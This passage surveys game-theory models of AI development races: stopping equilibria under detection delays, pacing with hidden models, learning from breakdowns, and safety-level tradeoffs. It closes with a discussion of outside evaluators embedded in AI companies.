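The discussion so far assumes each firm is sure that its rival will stop if stopping is in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival will never stop. In that case, as firms become faster at detecting that a rival has stopped, early stopping can become impossible and then possible again.

In the paper's numerical example, the disaster rate is 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 50% a year with its own progress and falls at a rate of 25% a year with its rival's. The discount rate is 10% a year. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A willing rival might stop now, or it might wait until it sees the firm stop. The table shows the firm's expected payoff in each case, in multiples of its current yearly profit.

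| Average time to notice a stop | Willing rival stops now, firm stops too | Willing rival stops now, firm waits for proof | Willing rival waits, firm stops first | Willing rival waits, firm races on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When firms see each other's progress only after a four-year delay, a firm that expects a willing rival to stop now does best to stop too. Waiting for proof would mean racing for years after the rival had stopped, at great risk. So two willing firms can stop together, although never stopping is also an equilibrium.

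With a delay of one year, proof arrives sooner, so each firm gains more by waiting for it than by stopping. As a result, the firms can no longer stop together. But the delay is still too long for either to want to stop first, so they race until disaster strikes.

With a delay of three months, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon. The firm prefers this to racing on, so early stopping is possible. In this example, early stopping is impossible only when the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years.

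The problem depends on the firms having little trust in each other. If each firm believed there was more than about a 12% chance that its rival was willing to stop, some form of early stopping would remain possible however fast the news travelled. The threshold is this low because the example assumes a high disaster rate.

### Seeing what a rival has not released

A real company can slow down without stopping for good, and may have models that its rivals don't know about. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the risk stays the same or grows as that gap widens. The firms are pacing if they advance only as fast as safety research.

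Now suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for that long before its rival responds. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, an eight-month lag lets the firm build a lead equal to four months of full-speed development.

The lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to an invented case. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 60% and lowers its rival's profit at a rate of 55%, and the discount rate is 10%. The disaster rate is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety research.

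| Disaster rate when ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 3% a year | 3 months |
| 4% a year | 8 months |
| 5% a year | 13 months |
| 30% a year or more | Pacing works at any lag |

At 2%, each firm would rather race even if its rival could see everything. At 30%, neither wants to get ahead of safety research, even in secret. Transparency matters between these extremes, where a firm stays at the slower speed because it expects its rival to start racing if the rival finds out it has sped up.

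Armstrong and colleagues found that seeing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, whereas in this model it helps firms hold back. In the earlier model, each team chooses only once, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In this model, firms keep watching each other and can respond to what they see. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms with complete knowledge of each other's AI models might still race.

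Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model produces neither profit nor danger before deployment. This assumption probably understates the problem with hidden models. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and the unreleased model can also cause harm inside the company. In May 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

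### Seeing what went wrong

In the bandit games described earlier, the news was usually a success, and players grew more pessimistic the longer they went without one. In *Breakdowns* (2015), Keller and Rady study the opposite case, where players try to find out how often a new technology fails. The longer it runs without a failure, the more optimistic they become.

In a simple version, a new technology earns each user 3 a year, while the established alternative earns 1. If the new technology is dangerous, it breaks down for each user once every two years on average, and each breakdown costs that user 8. A safe technology never breaks down, so a single breakdown proves that the technology is dangerous. Every year that one user runs the technology without a breakdown multiplies the odds that it is safe by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

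With a discount rate of 10%, a lone user should try the technology if it has more than a 14% chance of being safe. Two users who cooperate and share their results should try it if the chance is above 8%, since both can stop after the first breakdown. But each also has a reason to free-ride. At a believed 20% chance of safety, each can expect a total payoff of 12.5 if both start now. If one starts now and will continue until a breakdown, the other can expect 12.9 by waiting about a year and a half before joining, but neither learns anything if both wait.

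Reporting breakdowns slows the adoption of a dangerous technology, but it can speed up the adoption of a safe one, because a lack of reports becomes evidence of safety. Suppose a company gives a technology a 20% chance of being safe, and its rival then uses it for two years without reporting a breakdown. The company's estimate should rise to 40% if the rival would have reported any breakdown, but stay at 20% if the rival would have hidden them all. A company that wrongly assumes its rival would report breakdowns will be too confident that the technology is safe.

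This kind of learning requires accidents that people survive. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the first disaster ends all profits, so nobody can use it to make a better decision.

Players can also reduce the danger by waiting until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge at random intervals and can see how much the other has. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. The more its knowledge exceeds what the version requires, the lower the risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

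Making the technology safer can increase the total risk in this model. In one of the paper's examples, the states are not very hostile to each other and one is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 16% risk of disaster, both states deploy it immediately. We calculate from the example's figures that the race then has about a 17% chance of ending in disaster. If deployment carries a 21% risk instead, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait at first, and the chance of disaster over the whole race is only about 4%. Once the technology is safe enough that the states would deploy it anyway, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

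Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, it waits until it catches up, and the risk is higher when they are level. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the risk falls if it catches up. (The laboratory experiment on AI races found only weak evidence that falling behind makes people less careful.)

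### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. One of his proposals was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Anthropic had committed to this step and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it. These commitments are voluntary and don't bind either company to a particular pace of development.

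Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the lag between a company building an AI model and its rivals learning about it. In their theoretical model, this would allow pacing in more cases. But it works only if rivals learn what the evaluator finds. If the findings stay confidential, the evaluator may still make the company safer, but it gives rivals no new reason to hold back.

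The effect also depends on how much the evaluator tells rivals. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the greatest risks when two companies are almost level, and exact test scores could show them that they are. If the companies had agreed on a pace, the evaluator could report only whether each was keeping to it, so that rivals could respond to a breach without knowing exactly how close they were. None of these papers analyses such a limited report, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the threat that sustains pacing requires only that rivals can detect a breach.

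Reports of accidents would help other companies avoid the same mistakes, and would harm the reporting company less if they left out how capable the model was. Rivals could take reassurance from a period without reports only if they knew that the evaluator could see every serious accident and was free to disclose it.
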